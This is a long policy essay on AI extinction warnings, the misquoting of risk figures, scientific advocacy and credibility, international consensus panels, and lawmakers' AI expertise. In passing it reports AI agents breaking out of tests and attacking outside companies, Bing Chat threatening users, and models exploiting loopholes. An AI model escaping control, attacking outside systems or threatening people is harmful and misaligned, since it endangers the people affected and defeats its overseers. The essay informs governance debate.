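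Other researchers soon backed up this part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". As a current employee, Hubinger had more to lose by agreeing than a former one did. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", warned of a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

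All of these people chose to speak, however, as did the twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whose interviews the non-profit Palisade Research has published. Irving told Palisade that the chance of extinction was roughly 50%. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety staff are over-represented. An AI company employs thousands of people, so even if only one in fifty expected a catastrophe, journalists could easily find a dozen who did. An anonymous survey of all the staff at one company would test Coxon's claim far better than more interviews.

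### The 10 percent figure

In the days after the resignation, newspapers asked whether there was a 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone. Most of this coverage took the figure from Hubinger, who wrote that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Others used the same number for different things. Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10 percent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a panel of 272 experts who used a 10 percent threshold for much smaller disasters.

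| Source of the figure | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Nanda | Human extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median of 10% |
| Panel of 272 experts | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

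The survey therefore doesn't support the claim that AI researchers see a 10 percent chance of human extinction within ten years. Its general question has no deadline, and it also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their lives. The shortest deadline in the 2023 edition's extinction questions was a century. The 2024 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2042, so many of them probably place most of the danger beyond the next decade.

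Hubinger's own estimate also changed as news outlets repeated it. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly, but the summary at the top attributes the estimate to Anthropic's safety researchers in general and moves the deadline to "this decade", which ends years before the one he gave. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that he thought the chance was under 10 percent. The 2023 survey had been misreported in a similar way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recalls headlines announcing that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Those headlines omitted that the figure also covered disempowerment.

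An advocate could accurately say that about half of the 1,500 published AI researchers who answered the survey in 2024 saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or a comparably severe loss of human power. This wording is longer than "a 10 percent chance that AI kills us all", but a sceptical staffer who looks up the survey will find it is true.

### The case for speaking out

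People who want researchers to campaign argue first that researchers have information lawmakers need. Employees of frontier developers see new models before the public does, and they know which safety problems their company has not solved. Lawmakers can't get this information from published papers, particularly now that companies publish less. If these employees keep quiet, lawmakers will make decisions without it.

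Supporters also think building a dangerous technology creates a duty to warn about it. If an engineer found a crack in a bridge she had designed, we would expect her to tell the people driving over it, even if she was hired only to design it. On this view, Hinton and Bengio have a stronger obligation than an outside critic because they helped invent the methods behind current AI.

Third, advocacy would remain part of the debate even if researchers stayed silent. AI companies employ lobbyists, investors write opinion pieces, and politicians talk about racing China. If only scientists hold back, lawmakers hear mainly from people with money or elections at stake. Silence is also not obviously the more scientific choice. A researcher who privately sees a 10 percent chance of extinction but publicly discusses only her benchmark results gives a misleading picture of her views.

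### The case against

Opponents reply that knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in predicting its effects on society or in writing laws. Someone who knows how to train a model may know little about export controls, or about how a licensing system would affect small companies. When a famous scientist recommends a policy, listeners may trust the recommendation because of her scientific work, even if that work taught her little about policy.

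They also worry about public trust in scientists as a whole. If a few researchers warn that AI could kill everyone by 2030 and nothing happens, the public may ignore later warnings, including those from researchers who never made the prediction. Many people will remember only that scientists predicted the end of the world and were wrong. That reaction would be partly unfair, because a disaster given a 10 percent chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

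Company employees have interests as well. A warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to end civilisation also advertises its power, and a rich company can follow expensive safety rules more easily than a small rival can. Willison points out that Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 letter defending open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic instead called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. A crackdown might make the world safer, but it would also protect Anthropic's business. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

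Some of these interests conflict. Employees often own shares in the company, so a real slowdown could cost them a lot of money. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Such interests give lawmakers a reason to ask for evidence they can check, such as the results of outside tests, before relying on anybody's word, but they aren't evidence that the warnings are false.

The most fundamental objection is that the warnings are mistaken. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, said he had not signed the pause letter and disagreed with its premise. He argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a working understanding of the physical world. He also thinks people wrongly assume an intelligent machine would want to dominate. In his view, humans have that drive because they evolved as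 a social species, and engineers need not build it into a machine. Engineers can give AI systems goals and limits and refine them over time, he says, much as they made jet engines reliable through decades of testing. He has accused the heads of leading AI companies of using fear to win rules against open models.

The two sides differ most over the jet engine comparison. Engineers made flying safe partly by studying crashes, which killed hundreds of people at a time but left everyone else alive to learn from them. Hinton and Bengio fear that the first serious loss of control might be irreversible, leaving no second attempt. LeCun would reply that such a capable system won't appear suddenly, so engineers will find the faults in weaker versions. The loophole-seeking that researchers have already found in language models gives some support to both views. It shows that the goals engineers specify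 can go wrong in unexpected ways, and that engineers can discover this while the systems are still fairly harmless.

LeCun also campaigns, and he has his own interests. He was Meta's chief AI scientist while it released open models, and he has since founded a company to pursue an alternative to language models. A norm against advocacy would silence both him and Coxon. So the better objection is to researchers who campaign as if the whole field agreed with them. A witness can avoid this by separating what she has observed from what she predicts and what she wants the government to do, and by mentioning that prominent colleagues disagree.

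### What happens to a scientist's credibility

No experiment has settled how much trust AI researchers lose or gain by campaigning, but two studies of other sciences are informative. In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), Kotcher, Myers and colleagues randomly divided 1,235 Americans into six groups. Everyone read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one Facebook post by him. Depending on the group, he:

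- reported a recent finding
- described the risks of climate change
- discussed the pros and cons of different policies
- urged people to act, without naming a policy
- called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal power plants
- called for more nuclear power plants

Readers then rated his credibility, which was high in five of the groups and lower only when he called for nuclear power. Trust in climate scientists as a whole did not differ between the groups. So advocacy by itself did little harm, even when the scientist backed a particular policy, but the choice of policy mattered.

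With about 206 people in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations between two groups, and would often miss a smaller one. It is therefore good evidence against a large loss of credibility from one post, but it can't rule out a small loss that builds up as people see hundreds of such posts.

In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang found much more damage. He randomly assigned 4,260 participants to read either about the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election or about something neutral concerning the journal. Reading about the endorsement greatly reduced Donald Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* and lowered their trust in scientists in general. They also requested fewer of the journal's articles on vaccines when offered them.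 Biden supporters' trust rose slightly at most, and there was little sign that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

Most AI warnings are more like the Facebook posts than *Nature*'s endorsement, because they come from individuals and concern an issue instead of a candidate. This suggests that a researcher who testifies about loss of control risks little credibility. But if NeurIPS as an institution endorsed a pause that one American party supported and the other opposed, the result might be closer to what happened to *Nature*, and researchers who had no say in the decision could lose trust along with the organisers.

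The comparison with climate science has limits, though. Many of the researchers who warn about AI work for the companies building it, whereas Kotcher and colleagues' fictional scientist did not work for an oil company. Climate scientists also broadly agree that people are warming the planet, so a reader who checked the fictional scientist's claim would find support for it, while a reader who checks Coxon's will quickly find that LeCun disagrees. Both experiments tested members of the public, but a legislator may meet the same researcher several times and can ask staff to check her claims.

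More recent polling suggests that the public takes AI researchers' warnings seriously. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that Public First surveyed over 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Coxon resigned. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru inteligența artificială începe să sperie*, writes that the public considered the researchers' warnings genuine. But a poll taken at one time can't show whether the warnings raised or lowered trust, and people can believe a researcher is sincere without believing she is right.

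A version of Kotcher and colleagues' experiment could test this directly. Each participant would read the same warning about loss of control from a university professor, a current employee of an AI company or someone who had just resigned from one. The speaker would then ask for either more research, outside testing or a ban on superintelligence. With 500 people in each of the nine combinations, researchers could estimate how much credibility a speaker loses by working for an AI company and whether resigning restores it.

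## Reports and panels that state what scientists agree on

A legislator who hears Jacob Coxon warn of extinction and Yann LeCun dismiss the danger has no good way to judge who is right. A survey can show her how many researchers hold each view, but respondents answer alone and don't have to defend their views to anyone who disagrees. Some scientists therefore try to write a joint account of what their field knows, hoping governments will trust it more than any single witness.

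In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford researcher Bommasani (2025) divides the work of establishing what scientists agree on into three tasks. Evidence generation is original research, such as testing whether a model exploits a loophole. Evidence synthesis means collecting and weighing existing studies so that non-specialists can use them. Consensus formation means bringing a field's experts to general agreement based on accumulated evidence. A good synthesis may report that experts disagree and explain why, whereas forming a consensus involves bringing those experts together to find something they can all accept. Bommasani thinks AI has plenty of research, one very good synthesis and no real process for forming a consensus.

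### How the climate panel agrees on a text

Bommasani's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The United Nations set it up in 1988 to review what scientists know about climate change, and it has since produced six full assessments. Each goes through the same stages:

1. Nomination: governments and organisations put forward experts, with a CV and a list of relevant publications for each.
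2. Selection: a bureau of experts picks the authors for their knowledge of the topic, while balancing regions, genders, institutions and disciplines.
3. Drafting: the authors join one of three working groups, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, or on limiting climate change. They meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting.
4. Calibrated language: where uncertainty remains, the authors express it in standard phrases tied to probabilities. They can also describe rival interpretations and record dissent.
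5. Outside review: other experts and governments comment on successive drafts.
6. Approval: government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

Standard phrases with defined probabilities keep authors from being vague. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66 percent, "unlikely" at most 33 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 percent.

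Line-by-line approval may invite political meddling, but it also gives governments a stake in the result. Governments that have approved the summary are not supposed to reopen it in the UN's climate negotiations, so a delegation can't easily accept a finding one year and dispute it the next. The veto probably protects better against false statements than against omissions, because a summary can remain accurate after delegates cut an awkward sentence.

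The process is also slow. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that a climate assessment takes six to seven years and has become harder to approve as climate change has become more politicised. At that pace, an assessment of AI that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would come out in late 2028 at the earliest.

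### The International AI Safety Report

Bommasani admires the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. According to Britain's notice on the report, the interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The second edition followed in February 2026.

Bengio's team can work this fast partly because governments have much less power over the text. The rules Britain published for the first edition, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), give the chair the final say on the scope, the writers and the wording. Each country that attended the summit names one adviser, and the advisers meet at least twice to comment on drafts. If they can't agree, the chair decides, and an adviser who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or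 an appendix. The writers may also cite papers that have not been peer reviewed, which helps because results in this field are often out of date by the time they are published.

The drawback is that no government has committed itself to anything in the report. Readers must also trust its chair, Bengio, who signed both the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction. A sceptical minister could reasonably ask whether someone with such firm views should have the final say over the report's contents.

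The list of contributors partly answers that concern. Bengio's colleagues on the report include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophe, but also Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who think it meaningless to put a probability on the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). This group is unlikely to agree on how probable loss of control is, and the 2026 edition does not claim that they do. It judged that current systems fell well short of loss of control, but only five months later AI agents broke into outside companies, so even a yearly report can miss important evidence.

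The report's influence on other experts is easier to trace than its influence on law. The research agenda from Singapore's 2025 meeting of scientists and officials builds on the first edition, and the UN's new panel has adopted the report's idea of an evidence dilemma. But ministers seldom say which document changed their minds, and a lawmaker who cites a report may have reached her conclusion before reading it.

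### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its job is to publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military, without recommending policies. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied for its 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Secretary-General proposed 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two of any nationality.

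In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members of its artificial intelligence panel for three years. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour, two against (the United States and Paraguay) and two abstentions. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". US opposition is a serious weakness for the panel, because most frontier developers are based in the United States. Two Americans sit on the panel, but they serve as individuals.

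The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs in March. In July, after one three-day meeting in person and over 60 online, the panel published a preliminary report (2026). The report covers technical risk and many other subjects, including health care, jobs, elections, child safety and the languages that AI handles badly. The members state that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that scientists can't guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. They also warn that the gap between AI's capabilities and society's ability to manage the risks may lead to catastrophe.

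These statements matter because the panel that accepted them includes researchers from China, Russia, India, Nigeria and the United States, which makes its warning hard to dismiss as the view of a few people in California. But the members only affirm "broad" agreement, and none of them has to endorse every point. They also give no probability of catastrophe, which is much harder to agree on than whether a safety method is missing.

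| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | A bureau, from nominations | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
| What governments can do to the text | Approve the summary line by line | Comment on drafts | Nothing formally |
| What happens to disagreement | Calibrated phrases and rival interpretations | The chair decides, and advisers can add a dissent | Members affirm broad agreement |
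| Time per report | Six to seven years | About a year | Three months for the first, then yearly |

The panel's independence is in dispute. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complain that the panel's members played down their differences, although their mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. The panel's report lists its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions of their funding, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence. They also ask whether governments can filter the text as they do at the climate panel. The UN says the AI panel's findings are not subject to its review or approval.

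Influence from industry is harder to rule out. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Members already have to disclose their interests to the UN, so it would take little extra work to publish those disclosures and let outsiders judge for themselves.

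Part of the problem is that the resolution creating the panel left out detailed procedures, because governments could not agree on them. Developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel's administration and membership, and richer countries refused. When the Assembly appointed the members, Britain urged them to agree on and publish rules for handling evidence and differences of opinion.

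The panel has until spring to improve on its first attempt. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. Bengio's overlapping roles are another reason to publish clear procedures. He chairs one of the two main international assessments and co-chairs the other, and at least three other panel members also contributed to the 2026 safety report. Agreement between the two assessments is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between separate groups would be.

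### The proposal that NeurIPS should lead

Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, argues that a conference is a better place to form a consensus than a body that governments appoint. In his view, scientists must see the process as legitimate, so the participants should be experts and others should be able to join easily. The process must also be credible to outsiders, so the result has to rest on evidence and nobody can be pressured into it.

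Bommasani thinks NeurIPS best combines breadth and prestige. Over 16,000 people from many branches of AI attended in person in 2024, and Google Scholar ranks it seventh among all scientific venues on a measure of citations. The focus of the government summits on AI changes with politics. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris talked about the full range of AI risks, while in 2025 her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Bommasani also sees no sense in giving Bengio's team a second job when the synthesis already takes over a hundred people many months.

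He proposes three inexpensive trials:

- A standing working group would lead discussions throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference.
- A special track, for one year at first, would invite papers that look for agreement, such as surveys of scientists' views and analyses of conflicting evidence.
- Public debates would tackle questions on which researchers disagree, with surveys before and after to see whether anyone had moved.

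The trials would start with technical questions that are delaying policy, such as which tests of AI models to trust. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which tools those are. Researchers could use the trials to assess which tests measure what they are supposed to and how much each costs to run. Many safety benchmarks turn out to track general capability, so the most useful early result might be a list of tests that regulators should not rely on.

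The other question is which models a rule should cover. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, required developers to report safety tests for models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of word fragments in its training data. A model with 1 trillion adjustable values that learns from 17 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ calculations, right at the threshold. Regulators can measure this before a model is released, which is why they like it. But suppose better methods later let a developer build an equally capable model with a third of the computing. That model would need about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and escape the rule while being just as dangerous. Some researchers still defend such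 thresholds, others reject them, and others would combine them with test results or the number of users. Bommasani hopes that discussion would at least produce agreed principles for weighing a measure's reliability against how well it tracks risk.

### Is this a conference's business?

Bommasani argues that policy belongs within the scope of NeurIPS, though many attendees would say that the conference is for science and should leave policy alone. Bommasani's reasons are that peer review already forms a kind of consensus about what counts as knowledge, that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has always grown. In 2024, for example, a prize went to a paper about collecting feedback from people in different cultures, a topic nobody would have considered relevant at the first conference in 1987.

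The comparison with peer review is weak. Reviewers who accept a paper vouch for its quality, but other attendees can still think it is wrong. If NeurIPS announced that AI researchers consider a certain test reliable, it would be speaking for thousands of people who may not have taken part. Trust fell after *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden, which suggests that such an announcement could also reduce trust if the subject divides political parties.

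Bommasani's choice of subjects is a better defence, because researchers can judge whether a test gives consistent results without deciding whether governments should regulate AI. He accepts that some of the remaining questions, such as how much testing companies should have to pay for, aren't scientific. Setting a threshold, however, involves both kinds of question. Scientists can estimate how much a threshold would reduce risk, but deciding how much risk is acceptable is a political judgement.

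Companies' influence would also be harder to manage than he suggests. He acknowledges that NeurIPS depends on the AI industry for much of its funding and many of its attendees, but thinks it could handle this the way it handles reviewers' conflicts of interest. A reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, but a discussion of which models to regulate affects every employee of every frontier developer, and excluding them all would exclude many of the people who know most about the newest systems. It would be more realistic to disclose each participant's employer and report whether industry and university researchers reached different conclusions.

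The other main objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani points out that climate scientists also disagreed strongly, and reached a consensus only after years of effort. He also thinks people with opposite views of the future can agree on how to learn more. For example, many experts disagree about how much risk an openly released model adds to what people could already do without it, but they accept that the danger of releasing it should be judged by this marginal risk.

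The comparison with climate science is limited because climate scientists had well-tested physics and a long record of temperatures to argue over, while nobody has observed a superintelligence. But AI researchers do seem able to agree on what to study. Most respondents to the 2024 AI Impacts survey wanted more safety research, although their estimates of the danger differed widely. The UN panel's statement on missing control methods is another example. Bommasani's approach is therefore most likely to work on questions about measurement, and least likely to settle how worried a government should be.

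NeurIPS's position paper track is the closest thing it has to Bommasani's special track. It takes arguments about policy but does not ask authors to establish what the field agrees on, and few of the papers submitted to it in 2025 set out mainly to describe the state of the field. Bommasani's trials would need organisers who ask for that work and find a way to reward it. The debates would be the easiest to try, because NeurIPS workshops have held debates for years and the conference has surveyed its community before.

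### Why agreement can hide the worst outcomes

Bommasani acknowledges that his own model may play down extreme possibilities, because it rewards agreement and scientists agree most easily on expected outcomes for which they have numbers. In a well-known case, the climate panel's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because published research offered no sound way to estimate it. The report stated this omission, but a reader who remembered only the range would have missed the most dangerous possibility.

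The problem could be worse with AI, because experts disagree most about the most extreme risks. Suppose a panel included one researcher from the least worried quarter of the 2024 survey, who puts the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 1 percent, and one from the most worried quarter, who puts it at 25 percent. If the panel used the climate panel's vocabulary, they could both sign a statement that the outcome is "unlikely", since that word covers everything from 0 to 33 percent. A minister who read the statement would probably feel reassured, and would not learn that one of the signers put the risk at 25 percent.

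A consensus could also overstate the danger. If researchers who consider the fears silly don't bother to join, those who remain will agree too easily. Reporting the spread of estimates, and the reasons behind the highest and lowest, would help with both problems. The result would be harder to quote than a single sentence, and politicians could pick whichever end of the range suited them, but it would at least describe researchers' views accurately.

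### How much evidence should governments wait for?

If scientists need years to agree and may leave out the worst outcomes, a government that waits for consensus accepts those risks in the meantime. Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that require a heavy commitment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard can stop governments from getting the evidence they need.

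They first argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published an account of what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

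They also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies later. They point out that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, including Meta. The article's authors later added a note that some had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

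The criticism of the missing disclosures is fair, since readers could have used that information. But the omissions don't show that the argument is wrong, and another of the 17, Narayanan, was a prominent critic of the industry's claims. The tobacco comparison is imperfect. By 1965, large studies had linked smoking to cancer, and companies were casting doubt on that evidence. Evidence about loss of control is at a much earlier stage, so someone can ask for more in good faith.

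Casper and colleagues make a stronger argument when they distinguish between two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, for example by requiring them to register large models, document safety tests, report serious incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce information.

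Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reporting rule costs developers $20 million a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of revealing a problem in time to prevent $100 billion of damage. The expected benefit is $100 million a year, so the rule is worthwhile even though the danger will probably never appear. A ban that prevented the same damage but cost $200 billion a year would need far stronger evidence. People who fear extinction would object that no sum of money captures it, which makes the argument about strict rules much harder to settle.

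Casper and colleagues list 15 measures meant to produce evidence. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and Britain only one, its AI Security Institute. They expect the measures to add little burden because the largest developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily. That reasoning applies less to small companies. Companies could also fill the required documents with stock sentences, as researchers have done in conference impact statements. To counter this, Casper and colleagues would publish redacted versions and let courts compare one company's documents with another's.

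The two sides have since moved closer. In July 2025, all 17 researchers who wrote the 2024 article and three others published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* in the journal *Science*. They argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should also help produce evidence faster. Casper and colleagues had asked for something similar five months earlier. Bommasani and Casper also both contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A lawmaker would be wrong to present the two sides as one for regulation and one against.

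Scientists still disagree about what should happen while the evidence on a catastrophic risk is incomplete. The 2024 article called for a plan that matches policies to different conditions, but Casper and colleagues found this too vague to use. The plan would be more useful if it specified in advance which events would trigger each policy. For example, governments could agree that if AI agents break out of a test and attack outside computers, their developer must stop testing similar systems until independent experts have checked its safeguards. Scientists who disagree about the chance of extinction could still agree on whether such a break-out had happened. OpenAI's agents would have triggered this rule if governments had adopted it before July 2026.

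## Technical knowledge inside governments

If governments want to halt a developer's tests after its AI agents break out, somebody in government has to work out what happened and whether the new safeguards are good enough. Few legislators could judge this themselves, and most have no staff who could.

### What legislators and their staff know

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes meetings that García Martínez and her colleagues at the campaign group ControlAI held with British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), and the rest sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, usually meaning they had occasionally used a chatbot for a basic task such as help with a speech.

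Staffers knew slightly more than their bosses but had little time to learn more. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time helping constituents. Members of the devolved legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none.

The familiarity figure is an impression from ControlAI, an advocacy group with an interest in showing that lawmakers need briefings. García Martínez did not test anyone's knowledge. But she began by approaching parliamentarians already interested in AI, so their colleagues may know even less. The figure also predates the break-ins of summer 2026, which made many more politicians pay attention. Her staffing numbers are easier to check and have probably changed less.

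American legislators have more staff. A member of the House of Representatives has long been allowed up to 18 permanent staff, and senators usually have more. But a junior House staffer can spend half to three quarters of the week on constituents' questions and requests, and whoever covers technology often covers energy, finance and foreign affairs too. Turnover is high, so an office that has trained someone on AI may soon have to train a replacement.

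Committee staff specialise more, stay longer and work out much of the detail of bills. Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that their number has fallen by roughly 40 percent, while Congress gets more than 81 million communications a year, or about 150,000 per member. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, cites a 2016 survey in which 81 percent of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality, nonpartisan expertise very important, but only 24 percent were very satisfied with what they had. The survey is old, but it shows that the shortage began well before ChatGPT.

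Few members of Congress have technical training in AI. One exception is Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in the subject, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staffers keep coming to him because their bosses want to do something on AI but have given them no other direction.

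### Advisory offices

Congress used to employ its own technology analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. OTA studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. Committee heads requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved the reports. According to Transformer, OTA produced about 750 reports in 23 years. They ranged from quick reactions to long analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

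It is hard to say how much these reports changed the law. In 1983 OTA found little scientific support for screening employees with lie detectors, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so. The report probably helped, but trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban.

Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed the office in 1995 as part of a push for smaller government. Moran (2026) argues in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that this left lawmakers with few trustworthy sources of information apart from industry. He points out that six of the largest technology companies together employ over 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress.

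In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team to take over OTA's role. The team has grown from 49 people to over 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The six companies' lobbyists outnumber the team about three to one, although the lobbyists also work on tax and competition law, and the team covers all of science.

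Transformer gives figures that make it possible to compare the cost of a new OTA with what AI companies spend on lobbying.

| Item | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| OTA when it closed | 22 million |
| The same budget in today's money | 45 million |
| Estimated cost of a modern equivalent | About 100 million |
| Meta's lobbying, 2025 | 26 million |
| Google's lobbying, 2025 | 16.5 million |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbying combined, 2025 | 6 million |

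The four companies together spent $48.5 million, slightly more than OTA would cost at its old size. The $100 million estimate comes from Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's. He also thinks a new office would have to work differently because committees are less central to Congress than they were in the 1990s. Even $100 million is tiny compared with total federal spending. The obstacle is political, because voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff and few politicians want to argue otherwise.

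Other countries kept their offices. Germany's office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT appeared, one of the first by any parliament. Britain's Parliament funds the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which writes short, impartial briefings for both Houses. But even good briefings only help MPs who have time to read them or staff who can read them on their behalf, and García Martínez still found that most of the parliamentarians she met knew little about AI.

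Speed is also a problem, since even the yearly International AI Safety Report did not cover the summer's break-ins. A new OTA would therefore need to produce more quick responses and fewer long studies, which would give its bipartisan board less time to check each one.

### Privately funded fellows

Fellowships are a quicker way to get technical people into government. The Horizon Fellowship places experts in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies, and TechCongress places technologists in members' offices. The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains conservatives who already work in Congress or the administration. It also helps run a network that takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

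Private donors pay for much of this work. Open Philanthropy, for example, has funded Horizon as well as AI safety research. Critics worry that fellows bring their funders' views with them. A fellow may draft questions for a hearing, summarise a bill or suggest which experts to invite. A funder that picks people who share its outlook can influence this work without hiring a lobbyist.

Transformer reports complaints that too many fellowships have links to the technology industry, but the same worry applies to fellowships funded by donors who fear AI. A senator whose fellow comes from such a programme might hear a lot about loss of control and little about discrimination, and assume that most researchers have the same priorities.

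Supporters can reply that the member directs the fellow's work and is free to ignore the advice. An office that turned fellows away would rely more on lobbyists, so it would not be neutral. Kosar thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress borrows people from the private sector when it could hire them itself.

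Congress could afford to hire AI specialists. If each of its 36 standing committees hired one for the majority party and one for the minority, at an assumed cost of $200,000 a year per person, the total would be $14.4 million a year, less than Google spends on lobbying. Those salaries wouldn't attract OpenAI's best researchers, but Kosar thinks a specialist can help as long as she knows far more than the average legislator.

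The evidence that fellows change what an office does is mostly anecdotal. A researcher could compare offices that got a fellow with similar offices that asked for one but did not get one, looking at which bills they backed and which witnesses they called. If fellows from differently funded programmes led otherwise similar offices to call different witnesses, the critics would have a much stronger case.

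### Government institutes that test models

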